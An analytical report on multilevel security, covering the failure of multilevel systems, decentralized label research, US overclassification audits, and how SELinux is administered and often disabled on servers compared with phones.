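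Even a one-way link needs some return traffic to confirm that data arrived. A hostile program on the Secret side could vary the timing of these acknowledgments to send a message to the less classified side. The US Naval Research Laboratory's version of the pump therefore stores data temporarily and randomizes the timing of acknowledgments.

The cost of LITS, the RAF's stores system, rose as the RAF's requirements changed. When the Cold War ended, the government relaxed its classification rules, and almost all the remaining Secret information turned out to be static, such as manuals for nuclear bombs. The RAF put it on a CD and locked the CD in a safe. The £500 million paid for the whole system, not just for keeping two levels apart, but LITS still shows that changing what counts as secret can remove the need for an expensive mechanism.

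Most military sites found a cheaper solution, the system-high network. Everything on it is handled at the level of its most secret material, and every user has clearance for that level. Ordinary commercial computers will do, because they don't have to separate levels. Guards and one-way links connect the network to other networks.

Anderson's 1972 panel foresaw part of this. It predicted that computers would become cheap enough for each user to have one, but warned that people would still need to pass data to each other. Using separate systems was once exhausting. Paul Karger, who worked for the Air Force, described logging off a Confidential system, walking across a yard to another hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day. Today a switch on the desk connects one keyboard and screen to either of two computers.

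A Secret network overclassifies by design, since even a lunch menu typed on it counts as Secret until someone releases it. Multilevel products also lose their purpose on such a network. The customers who demanded A1 machines for users with nearly equal clearances paid for separation they hardly needed.

### The dispute over why multilevel security failed

One explanation is that the model doesn't fit the work, because people often need to move information down as well as up. Cryptosmith's account of military planning supports this, as do the frustration of ADEPT-50's users and the officers' wish to send Unclassified replies.

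Lipner puts more weight on the market. Vendors designed products for a broad range of customers, and the government bought too little to change that. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. Schaefer blames the evaluation process for driving away vendors that had been willing to try.

MacKenzie and Pottinger trace some of these troubles to rivalry between institutions. The National Security Agency (NSA) had a tradition of secrecy and of telling its contractors exactly what to build. Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, wanted a more open evaluation center and proposed putting it in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. In August 1980, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, told Walker he would go to the President to prevent this, though Inman had already agreed on a compromise with Walker's boss. The center became a separate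 unit within the NSA.

It later required the makers of approved verification tools to port them to Multics, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. The tools also came under export controls. Walker complained that the people who should have promoted the technology were killing it.

David Bell, co-author of the Bell-LaPadula model, and Roger Schell have argued that the products worked and that buyers gave up on them too early. The Pentagon's Multics system and SCOMP's long life support their view. Schaefer shares their regret and complains that a generation later almost nothing on the market offered as much protection as Multics. But a product can keep secrets well and still fail to deliver information to people cleared for it, and the evaluation center's own managers didn't want the products that were available to them.

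The order of events helps separate these explanations. ADEPT-50's users complained in the 1960s, long before the Orange Book existed, so slow evaluations can't explain their frustration. Evaluation delays also can't fully explain what happened to B1, since products with mandatory controls passed 28 evaluations and commercial customers still showed little interest. The lack of fit came first and probably helped keep the market small, but cost and delay may well have ended systems that would have suited a few customers.

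Case histories can't show how often multilevel systems failed, because nobody has published a count of how many were installed. The Orange Book figures cover evaluations, not machines in use. Classified sites rarely publicize systems that work, whereas a £500 million project attracts attention when it goes wrong. The histories also contain little about administrators turning labels off on a running system, so they are weak evidence for that form of decay.

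Most of the narrators also took part in the events. Schell promoted the security kernel and became deputy director of the evaluation center, where Schaefer was chief scientist. Lipner worked on the Air Force's early research and later managed security at Microsoft, a vendor of ordinary commercial systems. Their memories differ even on small matters, such as why IBM's security product RACF unexpectedly received the low C1 rating. Lipner recalls that it failed to clear old data from reused storage, while Schaefer says that IBM's customers wanted the option to turn off audit logging to gain speed.

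### Research systems with decentralized labels

In the mid-2000s, researchers built three operating systems, Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, that used decentralized information-flow control (DIFC), in which programs can create their own labels without a central authority. These systems did not have to wait for an Orange Book evaluation or depend on military buyers. *Transparent DIFC*, by Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates, describes how they worked and why hardly anyone adopted them.

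In Myers's original scheme, a label lists the owners of the data and the readers each owner allows. When a program combines two pieces of data, the new label keeps every owner from both. If the same owner appears on both labels, it keeps only the readers that owner allowed on both. Reader lists therefore shrink much as they did on ADEPT-50, but each owner can relax its own restrictions.

Flume uses simpler marks called tags. For a tag t, a program with the permission t+ may add t to its label, which roughly means it may read t's data. A program with t− may remove t from its label, which declassifies the data. Suppose a web server reads Alice's data and then Bob's. It now has both tags, so it can't send a page to either user unless a program with the right permissions removes the other user's tag. Asbestos dealt with this by dividing a long-running program into "event processes", each with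 its own label, so that handling Alice's request does not change the label used for Bob's.

Developers have to write that division into the program. According to Liu and colleagues, all earlier decentralized systems required developers to rewrite or modify their software to add and remove labels. When several programs work together, separate development teams have to coordinate the changes. Asbestos also had its own interface, which was incompatible with existing software. HiStar and Flume could run ordinary Unix programs, but a program still needed changes to use the finer labels. Exceptions also returned when Flume's developers adapted a wiki, because they treated the web server as a point where all data was declassified.

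Liu and colleagues consider this development work a major reason for the lack of adoption. The explanation is plausible, but they offer no survey of developers who considered such a system and rejected it. They also had a reason to favor this explanation, since they were presenting T-DIFC, a system designed to avoid that work. T-DIFC reads the logs that applications already write. When a log entry shows that Alice has signed in, the operating system switches the process to Alice's label without any change to the application. Liu and colleagues report that this worked on 15 popular open-source programs. But an administrator still has to study each program's log messages and write rules to match them, so part of the work moves from the developer to whoever maintains the policy.

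## Audits of government classification

The rules of the high-water mark and the system-high network both cause over-labeling. People who choose labels by hand over-label too, and most of the evidence on how often comes from the US government. Its officials classify information by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Each label is a prediction about a leak that will probably never happen, and an auditor who disagrees with it is making another prediction. Published estimates of the share of documents that are over-classified range from about a quarter to 90%.

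### Officials' estimates

The figure of one half comes from a House hearing on August 24, 2004. The chairman, Christopher Shays, asked whether overclassification was a 10 percent problem or a 90 percent problem. Carol Haave, the Pentagon official responsible for counterintelligence and security, eventually answered, "How about if I say 50/50?" William Leonard, who directed the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, thought the problem was even worse. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reminded Congress of both answers. Its own collection of questionable secrets included General Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours.

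Neither official cited a count, and they were estimating different things. According to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, Haave's estimate of half included documents that deserved a lower classification level, such as Secret instead of Top Secret. Leonard's estimate of half covered information that met the written criteria but that, in Leonard's judgment, should have stayed unclassified because secrecy did more harm than good. Leonard considered information classified in violation of the criteria a separate and growing problem.

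Advocates sometimes give higher estimates. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records* puts overclassification at 75% to 90%, a range so wide that it seems to be based more on impressions than on measurement.

### Counts from sampled documents

GAO auditors checked 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense against the president's executive order on classification, which sets the criteria for classifying documents and the markings they must carry. They questioned the classification of 29 documents, or 26%. Far more, 93, had at least one marking error. 42% didn't give the required information about their sources, and 25% had improper declassification instructions. A document with a marking error can still be classified at the right level, as when a memo is correctly marked Secret but doesn't name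 the older report it draws on.

The 26% includes documents that treated similar information differently in different places. One of the labels in such a document was wrong, but it may have been too low rather than too high, so the figure isn't a rate of overclassification. Nobody knows how many classified documents the Pentagon holds, so GAO also couldn't draw a random sample, and the figure can't be extended to the rest of the department.

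In 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required inspectors general to evaluate their own agencies. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) covered 1,260 classified documents and 342 classification guides, which tell staff what to classify and at what level. That is more than ten times as many documents as GAO reviewed, but the summary of findings mentions only "some instances of over-classification" and gives no percentage. The most common discrepancy was again incorrect marking. Some of the incorrect marks limited who could receive a document, whatever its classification level.

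National policy did not define over-classification, so the evaluators used a working definition from Leonard's old office. Information was over-classified if it failed one or more of the standards for being classified at all. A Secret document wrongly marked Top Secret doesn't seem to count under this definition, though it belongs in Haave's half. Nothing in Leonard's half counts either, since all of it met those standards.

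The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the evaluation superficial and said it dealt mainly with procedure rather than substance. Procedure is easier to audit because anyone can see that a source list is missing, while judging whether a paragraph about a radar should be Secret takes some knowledge of radar. The inspector general followed up in 2016. According to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*, a page on a site that collects government records, the Pentagon had by then fully carried out two of the 13 recommendations and partly carried out the other 11.

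The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) has the newest counts. The office's inspectors visited five agencies, reviewed 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. That rate covers levels that were too high or too low as well as faulty markings. The share of documents with the wrong level is therefore at most 34%, and probably well below that, because the most frequent fault was a missing list of sources.

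The two teams looked at different kinds of agency, so the drop from GAO's 84% to 34% is not evidence of improvement. Four of the five agencies in the later sample mostly read other agencies' classified material and produced little of their own. One had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but the inspectors found that most were email replies and forwards.

### Reversals on appeal

Appeals provide a different kind of evidence, because a panel rules on the substance of each document. Someone who wants a classified document asks the agency to review it, and can appeal within the agency if it refuses. If that appeal fails, the case can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, among others. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals.

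| Outcome | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 140 |
| Released in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept classified | 7 | 38 |

The panel overruled the agency at least in part on 26 of 33 documents, or 79%. Counting by pages gives a less clear result, because 59% of the pages were in documents that the panel released only in part.

The 79% figure is weak evidence about classified documents in general, because requesters pick documents they expect to get released or badly want, and only persistent requesters reach the panel. Also, papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961, the subject of one appeal, could have been rightly secret then and harmless 60 years later. The reversals are better evidence that agencies fail to lower labels once the reason for them has gone.

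Appeals are also too slow to correct many labels. The panel received 34 new cases that year and closed 58, most of them without a ruling. About 1,200 were waiting, and at that pace the panel would need around 50 years to clear the backlog. The executive order encourages people with clearances to challenge labels, but only one such challenge reached the panel that year, and the panel upheld the label.

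### Why people choose the higher label

Haave told the 2004 hearing that officials rarely overclassify out of malice, explaining that "people have a tendency to err on the side of caution" (The Washington Times, 2004). The September 11 commission had just concluded that the government's security requirements "nurture overclassification" and so keep agencies from sharing what they know about terrorists.

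In a 2011 report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro traced this caution to lopsided incentives. An official who fails to protect a secret risks discipline and public blame, but classifying something needlessly carries almost no risk, even though the executive order allows sanctions for that too. Goitein and Shapiro also cited officials' wish to hide misconduct and their lack of time. Their proposals included requiring officials to explain their decisions, conducting spot audits, and giving small cash prizes to people who successfully challenge a classification.

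A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that leaving a real secret unmarked would cause a clerk 100 units of trouble, while marking a harmless document takes the clerk 1 unit of effort. The clerk is then better off marking any document with more than about a 1% chance of being a real secret. Now suppose the needless label also causes colleagues 24 units of trouble, because they can't read the document or have to find a secure room to read it in. If the clerk bore that trouble too, it would make sense to mark only documents with more than a 20% chance. A sensible clerk therefore labels the documents between 1% and 20%, even though those labels do more harm than good.

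In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed a way to make the harm of withholding information visible. Leaders would decide how much total risk to accept, and each access to a document would use up some of that allowance. Agencies were supposed to share information until the allowance was used up, so an agency that shared too little would also miss its target.

Copying a label is even easier than choosing a high one. In fiscal year 2024, only 1,661 officials could decide that new information was secret. Everyone else with a clearance classifies derivatively, which means carrying over the label from a source document or a guide, so one label that is too high at the source can spread to many later documents. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, agencies reported 58,501 original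 decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original one. The oversight office then stopped collecting these counts because agencies' data were so poor. An inflated label copied this way is hard to categorize as either overclassification or label creep, because a person applies it but a rule supplies it.

Labels on individual paragraphs limit the spread of classification, because a writer who borrows only an Unclassified paragraph does not have to copy the Secret label of the whole document. Good classification guides would help too, but the Information Security Oversight Office found eight of the nine it reviewed deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency that had a compliant guide, none of the employees interviewed knew it existed.

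Secrets can also be useful to the organization that holds them. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a bipartisan commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997, argued that agencies treat secrets as assets and share them only in exchange for other agencies' secrets. The commission wanted Congress to govern classification by law and require a demonstrable need for each secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that these recommendations were largely ignored.

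The incentive argument is plausible, but people may also misclassify information because they don't know the rules. Eight of the 19 Pentagon organizations that GAO examined left basic principles of classification out of their training. In a later report, described in Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022), the inspector general warned that faulty guides raise the risk of both over- and under-classification. Ignorance should produce both kinds of mistake, whereas fear of blame should produce mostly over-classification. The oversight office's inspectors check for both, so counting each separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

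### When a high label is reasonable

Some labels that look excessive may be right. One invoice for a warship's food is harmless, but a year of invoices could reveal the size of the crew and when the ship sails. The executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the criteria for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. A reviewer who reads documents one at a time may count an invoice's defensible Secret label as an error.

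The aggregation argument is a serious objection to sample audits, but it justifies less secrecy than officials might like. The provision covers the compilation and does not make every invoice secret. The clerk who labels an invoice seldom knows what else an adversary has collected, and almost any document could be the missing piece of something, so the argument sets no limit on what could be classified. Since 2009 the executive order has also required officials in significant doubt to choose the lower level, or not to classify at all. Aggregation also can't easily explain GAO's finding that similar information was labeled inconsistently within a single document.

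Overly cautious classification also weakens security, because people have less reason to take a label seriously when it appears on trivial documents as well as sensitive ones. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes the Moynihan Commission's view that "Secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall."

The lattice rules do not account for aggregation. The join of two Unclassified labels is Unclassified, no matter how much the two files reveal together. A system that computes labels by joins can therefore label a revealing collection too low, and it can also label a harmless note too high.

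### Controlled Unclassified Information

Agencies also invented labels for information that was neither classified nor public. The United States had more than 50 of these, including "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive", and some agencies created theirs without consulting others. At the 2004 hearing, Representative John Tierney described a Pentagon testing report whose contents had been public for almost a year, in open testimony and on websites. When the committee asked to release the report, the Pentagon sent it marked "For Official Use Only". A statement at a 2005 hearing, reproduced in beSpacific's *Hearing on Overclassification of Government Documents*, called such markings "pseudo-classifications". They could also be confused with real classifications, as when civilian agencies sent the National Archives papers marked "Confidential", which there meant a level of national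 security secrecy.

In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to replace all this with one scheme, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The Information Security Oversight Office, which runs it, gave agencies until the end of 2020 to issue their policies. By the end of fiscal year 2024, only half of the 82 agencies it follows said they had finished, and 41% said they had put the required computer safeguards in place. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish its policy at the end of 2029. The National Archives, which the oversight office is part of, had not finished either. The pandemic caused some of the delay. In 2022 the White House began to consider replacing the 2010 order, and many agencies slowed down while they waited for the outcome.

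Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that rules to extend the scheme to contractors across the government were still pending in October 2026, 16 years after the order. Under the proposal, contractors would have to report a breach within 72 hours, and those that fell short on security could face penalties under the False Claims Act. But an industry source told Starks that agencies don't always mark the information clearly and that many contractors don't know exactly what it includes. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, describes the same uncertainty over what to protect and who must identify it. A contractor that is unsure whether information is controlled has good reason to treat it as if it were.

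The label may also become more powerful. According to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, in July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for authority to withhold information that carries it from the public. If Congress agrees, a needless label would do much more damage than it does now as a handling instruction.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

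Recent changes to classification have mostly been reviews, tools and individual releases that left the criteria unchanged. ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data* describes a March 2025 executive order that gave agencies 45 days to report whether their policies classify more than national security requires. The Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out that existing rules already required agencies to review their classification guidance.

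The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) names overclassification as a priority, but the board can only advise. The board was still asking for the release of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence on al-Qaeda from the three years before the September 11 attacks, which the commission that investigated the attacks had wanted published. The president can act much faster. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump gave the acting intelligence director wide freedom to declassify, which alarmed former officials. Such releases lower the labels on particular documents without changing the classification habits that produced those labels.

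The number of documents keeps growing. In November 2026 the Defense Department introduced a system to make its classified material easier to manage, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

### Labels chosen by software

The Information Security Oversight Office recommends marking tools for classified email. The tools offer stored entries for classification levels and sources and help the writer fill in the required marks. They should prevent many of the errors that auditors find most often, such as missing source lists. An agency's error rate could then fall sharply even if it kept classifying information at the same levels.

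None of the rates above can be applied to levels that software picks, because they come from people who worried about blame and were short of time. Fear of blame affects software only through the people who set its defaults. Software errors also follow a different pattern, because a bad rule mislabels every document it matches. A sample of 161 documents might miss those errors entirely or consist largely of them. The audits also don't distinguish levels that people chose from levels they copied, and they didn't test labels that a system raises automatically as a session reads data.

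Existing labels on government files are a poor standard for evaluating labeling software, because scoring a program by how often it agrees with them would reward it for reproducing their overclassification.

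## SELinux on servers and on phones

Most people who use SELinux don't have to choose labels, because its type tables come with the system. The NSA released SELinux in 2000, and within a few years some Linux distributions (the packaged versions people install) enabled it by default. Android adopted it in 2013.

On a server, the administrator can edit the SELinux policy or stop enforcing it, and administrators have a reputation for turning enforcement off. A phone's owner has no setting for either. Servers and phones use the same enforcement mechanism, so the difference must come from something else, such as who writes the policy, what software it covers or who has to deal with refusals.

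### A blocked web server

SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics* (2026), a guide to a commercial Linux distribution, describes a common failure. An administrator moves a website from its usual directory to a new one, /srv/wwwcustom. The web server runs as type httpd_t, which may read files of type httpd_sys_content_t, the type of everything in the usual directory. Files in the new directory have the general-purpose type var_t, so SELinux stops the server from reading them even though ordinary file permissions allow it. In a similar example in Red Hat's *Using SELinux*, the administrator first has to fix a refusal caused by the server using an unusual network port. After that, the visitor sees only a "403 Forbidden" error.

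SELinux records the refusal in a log. The entry gives the program, the file, their types and the refused operation, here getattr, which requests the file's size and other attributes. It doesn't give the cause, which may be a wrong label on the file, a missing rule in the policy, or an intruder who has taken over the server. According to SUSE, refusals during setup are usually easy to fix, but one that appears after the server has run for a while may be a blocked attack. Some refusals are never logged, because the policy's writers added rules to suppress entries they considered noise.

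The safest repair is to relabel the directory. The administrator adds a pattern that marks everything under /srv/wwwcustom as web content, then runs a command that applies the label to the existing files. The access rules don't change, and the server gains access only to that directory.

Administrators can make a repair with less thought by using audit2allow, a tool that converts logged refusals into rules that would have allowed them. Here it would write a rule giving httpd_t access to var_t, a type that also covers files unrelated to the website. Once the server can read that type, an intruder who takes over the server can read any of those files that ordinary permissions leave open. The first generated rule would cover only getattr, so the server would fail again when it tried to open the file. The administrator can repeat the process for each new refusal, or set SELinux to permissive,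 let the server run, and convert all the logged refusals at once. If the log includes a blocked attack, audit2allow will write a rule that permits it. SUSE warns that the tool "does not understand context or intent" and tells administrators to review its rules before installing them.

An administrator can also make only httpd_t permissive. The web server may then do whatever ordinary permissions allow, while SELinux logs its violations and still enforces the rules on other programs. This exemption lasts through restarts until someone removes it. Another command makes the whole machine permissive until the next restart, and a line in a configuration file makes that permanent. SUSE's troubleshooting steps begin with the machine-wide command to check whether SELinux is causing the problem, so even an administrator who follows them turns enforcement off for a while.

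Disabling SELinux goes further, because the machine then loads no policy, logs no violations and puts no labels on new files. A hurried decision to disable it is hard to reverse, since turning SELinux back on means relabeling the file system, and Red Hat warns that a machine with unlabeled files may fail to start.

| Response | What SELinux lets the web server use | Other programs | How to undo it |
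|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the directory | The new directory, as web content | Still restricted | Remove the pattern and relabel |
| Add generated rules | Files of type var_t anywhere on the machine | Still restricted | Remove the added rules |
| Make httpd_t permissive | Everything | Still restricted | One command |
| Make the machine permissive | Everything | Unrestricted | One command |
| Disable SELinux | Everything | Unrestricted | Restart and relabel the file system |

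Relabeling is a small change, but an administrator has to learn a lot to know that it is the right one. Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off*, written by someone who had defended SELinux for years, argues that people with a job to finish won't spend a week studying SELinux to make one small adjustment. They follow the instructions in the refusal message and install a generated module they can't evaluate. Six months later, a system update changes the policy, the module conflicts with it, and nobody remembers what the module did or how to remove it.

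This administrator used Fedora, a community distribution sponsored by Red Hat, and describes several failures within two weeks. One machine would not start. A mail server sent an empty newsletter because the program that signs emails could no longer reach the one that sends them. A laptop locked its owner out after an upgrade to a test version of Fedora, and relabeling didn't help. The post is one person's complaint, but it shows how someone who understood the correct repair could still decide permissive mode was sensible.

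### Why the policy is so large

In their 1995 prototype, Badger and colleagues tried to keep type tables manageable by letting one statement assign a type to a directory and everything below it. They wrote a small sample policy and expected people to refine it by adding user roles and confining each system service more tightly.

Such refinement makes the tables grow. Suppose a new program comes with three file types, for its settings, logs and temporary files. If ten existing programs, such as the backup and log-management tools, need access to all three types, the policy needs 30 new combinations before it covers anything the new program itself needs to access. An unnecessary combination usually goes unnoticed because, unlike a missing one, it doesn't break anything.

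By 2003, the example policy for SELinux had more than 50,000 statements and over 700 program types and groups of types. Its developers had built it largely by proposing rules for an application, running the application, and refining the rules when it violated them. Researchers tested whether the policy protected the most trusted programs from less trusted ones. They looked for cases where an untrusted program could write to something a trusted program read, which Biba's integrity rules forbid. There were too many cases to consider together, so they worked through them in small groups, deciding whether to trust the writer, remove one of the programs, take away a permission or have the trusted program check its input. They ended up with 30 trusted types, half of them for rarely used administrative programs, and five places where trusted programs still needed safer ways to handle untrusted input.

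That result is partly encouraging, because the policy could be made to meet a fairly simple security goal. But specialists did the work with their own analysis software, and most of their decisions still depended on knowing what each program was for.

Red Hat's *Information Gathering Tools* lists 3,001 types and 262,796 rules that allow access in a later policy, from version 7 of the company's commercial distribution. The policy also had 156,710 rules that keep refusals out of the log, which helps explain why a program can fail without leaving an entry. With about 550 program types, a plain table of programs against types would have some 1.65 million cells, compared with 20 in the 1995 sample. Each cell would also have to distinguish among 77 classes of object, such as files, directories and network connections.

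These numbers exaggerate growth since 2003, because Red Hat counted rules after the software had expanded each compact statement into many separate ones. They also don't measure how hard the policy is to use. An administrator who runs standard software in standard places may never need to read a rule. For common changes, the policy has ready-made switches (158 in version 7), including one that lets the web server use files stored on another machine. The trouble starts when the administrator needs something the policy writers did not foresee. Finding out how well people cope with that requires experiments.

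A machine can report that SELinux is enforcing while some of its programs face almost no SELinux restrictions. The policy most servers use mainly restricts services that run for a long time or face the network. Red Hat's figures for version 7 include about 50 program types that SELinux leaves unconfined and at least 22 that are permissive.

### How often administrators turn it off

In *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2023) writes that many administrators have been disabling SELinux for almost as long as distributors have been enabling it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, describes operators who often disable or bypass such policies instead of adjusting them. Neither source gives a figure for how often this happens. It is widely believed among people who know Linux well that disabling SELinux is common,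 but the measurements behind that belief are poor.

The largest set of numbers comes from Smolt, a program that sent details of a computer's hardware and settings to the Fedora project if the user agreed. In February 2008 its website showed SELinux enabled on 162,262 of 347,347 machines, or 46.7%. But Smolt had begun collecting this setting properly only with Fedora 8, the newest release, and a reply in *SELinux smolt stats* explained that the site counted machines without data as disabled. The figure therefore doesn't show that most Fedora users had turned SELinux off.

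In the message *SELinux smolt stats*, SELinux developer Morris (2008) tried to correct the total by counting only the versions that reported the setting. That left 136,719 machines, from which Morris estimated that at least 74% had SELinux enabled. But the site listed 162,262 machines as enabled, which is more than 136,719, so this estimate can't be right either. The 74% seems to come from dividing 136,719 by the 185,085 machines listed as disabled, which doesn't measure anything useful.

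A direct query of the Fedora 8 records gave a very different result. Morris reported that 94% of those machines had SELinux enabled, counting those in permissive mode. A month later, Stephen Smalley of the NSA called the public statistics page "essentially useless in its current form" in a message quoted in *SELinux smolt stats* (Nemoy, 2008). Some entries on the page confused the type of policy with whether the machine was enforcing it.

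Later figures have similar gaps. In the July 2010 discussion *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, Sundaram (2010) put the share of machines with SELinux enabled at 68.9%, and Gaudreault (2010) noted that another 18.7% were "Unknown". The share without SELinux enabled was therefore between about 12% and about 31%, depending on how many of the unknown machines had it on. Some of the machines also ran distributions that barely supported SELinux, so nobody had switched it off on them.

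Smolt's data came from volunteers, and it's unclear which way that biased the results. People who agree to send data may be more willing to accept defaults than people who refuse. Morris (2009), in *What I HATE about F11*, observed that the share with SELinux enabled jumped at each new release, when many machines had just been installed with the default, and then declined. Most reporting users still left SELinux on.

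The sample also provides little evidence about servers. Organizations often install servers with automated scripts, and in *SELinux removed from desktop cd spin?*, Farris accepted another developer's point that Smolt missed most such installations. It is possible that most Fedora desktop users left SELinux on while many server administrators turned it off, so the desktop figures can't confirm or refute the common belief about servers.

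The evidence for servers is mainly anecdotal. In 2012 someone asked a mailing list for statistics on production machines, and Peltier replied with the settings at one university's research computing group (*selinux on/off percentage*, 2012). Almost all the group's servers were enforcing SELinux, and the one or two exceptions had old software that would have taken months to sort out. All the desktops had SELinux off because managing it alongside research work was too difficult. In the Fedora discussion two years earlier, a developer wrote that nobody he knew enabled it, while Gaudreault reported no more than 20 or 30 refusals in almost a year. These accounts may not be representative, since people who have had trouble are probably more likely to post, and people tend to know others who work as they do.

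Nobody seems to have published a scan of a representative set of servers or a study of their configuration files. A precise figure for the share of servers with SELinux off deserves no weight if no sample or method supports it.

Corbet's article is about a kernel change that removed one way of disabling SELinux on a running machine. During several years of warnings, only one person reported that the change had broken anything. This doesn't show that disabling was rare, because Fedora and similar distributions had already removed that method from their own kernels, and administrators could still disable SELinux at startup or switch it to permissive mode at any time.

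Sometimes vendors make the exception themselves. Version 16 of SUSE's server distribution enforces SELinux by default, but the package that prepares it for SAP's business software sets the machine to permissive. Red Hat's update notice *RHBA 2023:0112* (2023) lists as a fix a change that made the SELinux type for the company's own reporting client permissive. According to Horky's *The SELinux problem that cast a months long shadow*, a Red Hat update in February 2024 crashed the reporting service on every SELinux-enabled machine. The company released a patch two days later but couldn't install it on customers' machines itself, so it had to work out who was affected and how to reach them. If the company that maintains the policy can miss such a conflict in testing, ignorance can't explain all of its customers' difficulties.

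### Android and its owner-set policy

Google shipped SELinux on Android in permissive mode in 2013, then enforced it for a few critical services, and from Android 5.0 in 2014 enforced it for every process. Google writes the core policy, and phone manufacturers add rules for their own hardware and services.

Under Google's compatibility requirements, a phone must run SELinux in enforcing mode with no permissive program types. Google's tests check this. They also check prohibitions that manufacturers' additions may not override, such as a ban on apps reading or writing raw storage devices. A manufacturer can't ship a phone with Google's apps if it fails these tests. The phone's owner has no menu for changing the mode. Some phones allow the operating system to be replaced, but that takes far more effort than changing the mode on a server, which takes one command.

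On phones, therefore, engineers and app developers see SELinux's refusals, while most owners never learn that SELinux exists. When an engineer at a phone company adds a fingerprint sensor and SELinux blocks its driver, the engineer sees the log before the phone goes on sale and can add a rule to allow it. If an app tries something forbidden, its developer sees the failure and has to find another way to do it.

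Owner-set policies still become complex. In *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018), Im, Chen and Wallach traced Android's policy through its public change history up to August 2018. Because one line can cover whole groups of types, they expanded each rule into the basic combinations it permits and counted those. For example, a line that lets a group of 10 program types read a group of 20 file types counts as 200 combinations. By this measure, the policy's complexity grew exponentially, and Im and colleagues expected that people would eventually be unable to understand it without new tools. Tizen, an operating system backed by Samsung that uses a simpler form of MAC, had only 2,134 rules.

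The number of rules doesn't show whether protection got better or worse. After researchers found the Stagefright flaws in Android's media software in 2015, Google split one large media service into several smaller ones with separate permissions. The split added types and rules, but a flaw in one service now gives an attacker less access. A policy with few rules could also be loose, because a single rule can allow almost everything.

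Google used such broad permission early on. A policy change titled "Make all domains unconfined" lifted most restrictions from the program types so that the policy would not break the phone. Google then tightened the types one by one and had undone the change by Android 6.0. An administrator who makes a server permissive may also intend to tighten it later, but Google had staff assigned to the work, a public record of what remained, and later releases to finish it in. According to Im and colleagues, Google employees wrote most of the policy changes.

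Manufacturers had less experience, and the Android 5.0 requirement forced them to write rules for their own components in a hurry. Their policies showed recurring mistakes. Some manufacturers left new files with a default type and then gave a service access to that type, so the service could also use unrelated files with the same type. Others ran their own services under one of Google's existing program types and widened that type's permissions. The policies also contained rules with no apparent use. Im and colleagues describe manufacturers using audit2allow, which produces the first of these mistakes if nobody corrects the labels.

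Google's prohibitions catch the most dangerous additions, but no list of prohibitions can show whether a particular sensor needs a particular file. Testing also finds missing permissions more reliably than unnecessary ones, because a missing permission makes something fail. A phone may therefore enforce a policy that is looser than it should be.

### Other label schemes that lasted

Windows has given programs and files integrity levels since Vista in 2007. Web browsers can run code from websites at Low, ordinary programs and documents are at Medium, and administrative tools run at High. A program can't modify anything above its own level, so an attacker who takes over a Low browser process can't alter the user's documents. By default, the process can still read them.

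Biba's strict rule would also stop programs from reading data less trustworthy than themselves. Microsoft kept the half of the model that rarely interrupts users and dropped this half to avoid frequent prompts asking them to confirm what they were doing. A Medium word processor can therefore open a Low file and stay at Medium. In a common attack, the file exploits a flaw in the word processor, and the attacker's code runs at Medium, where it can change the user's documents. LOMAC would have lowered the word processor's level when it opened the file, with all the side effects that Fraser found.

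Mail guards such as SCOMP's lasted because they do much less than a general-purpose system. They pass messages only upward, and nobody installs new applications on them. Their operators can fix the permitted formats and destinations in advance, while an ordinary server's workload keeps changing.

Meta's Policy Zones come closer to full information-flow control. Meta labels data with the purposes for which it may be used, and Policy Zones check those labels as data passes between programs and databases. If a job copies data from a table restricted to one feature into an unlabeled table, the system flags a violation. Engineers can label the second table too, block the job, or reclassify its output if the restriction no longer applies, which amounts to declassification. They first run a new zone in a mode that only logs violations, then switch to blocking once they have resolved them.

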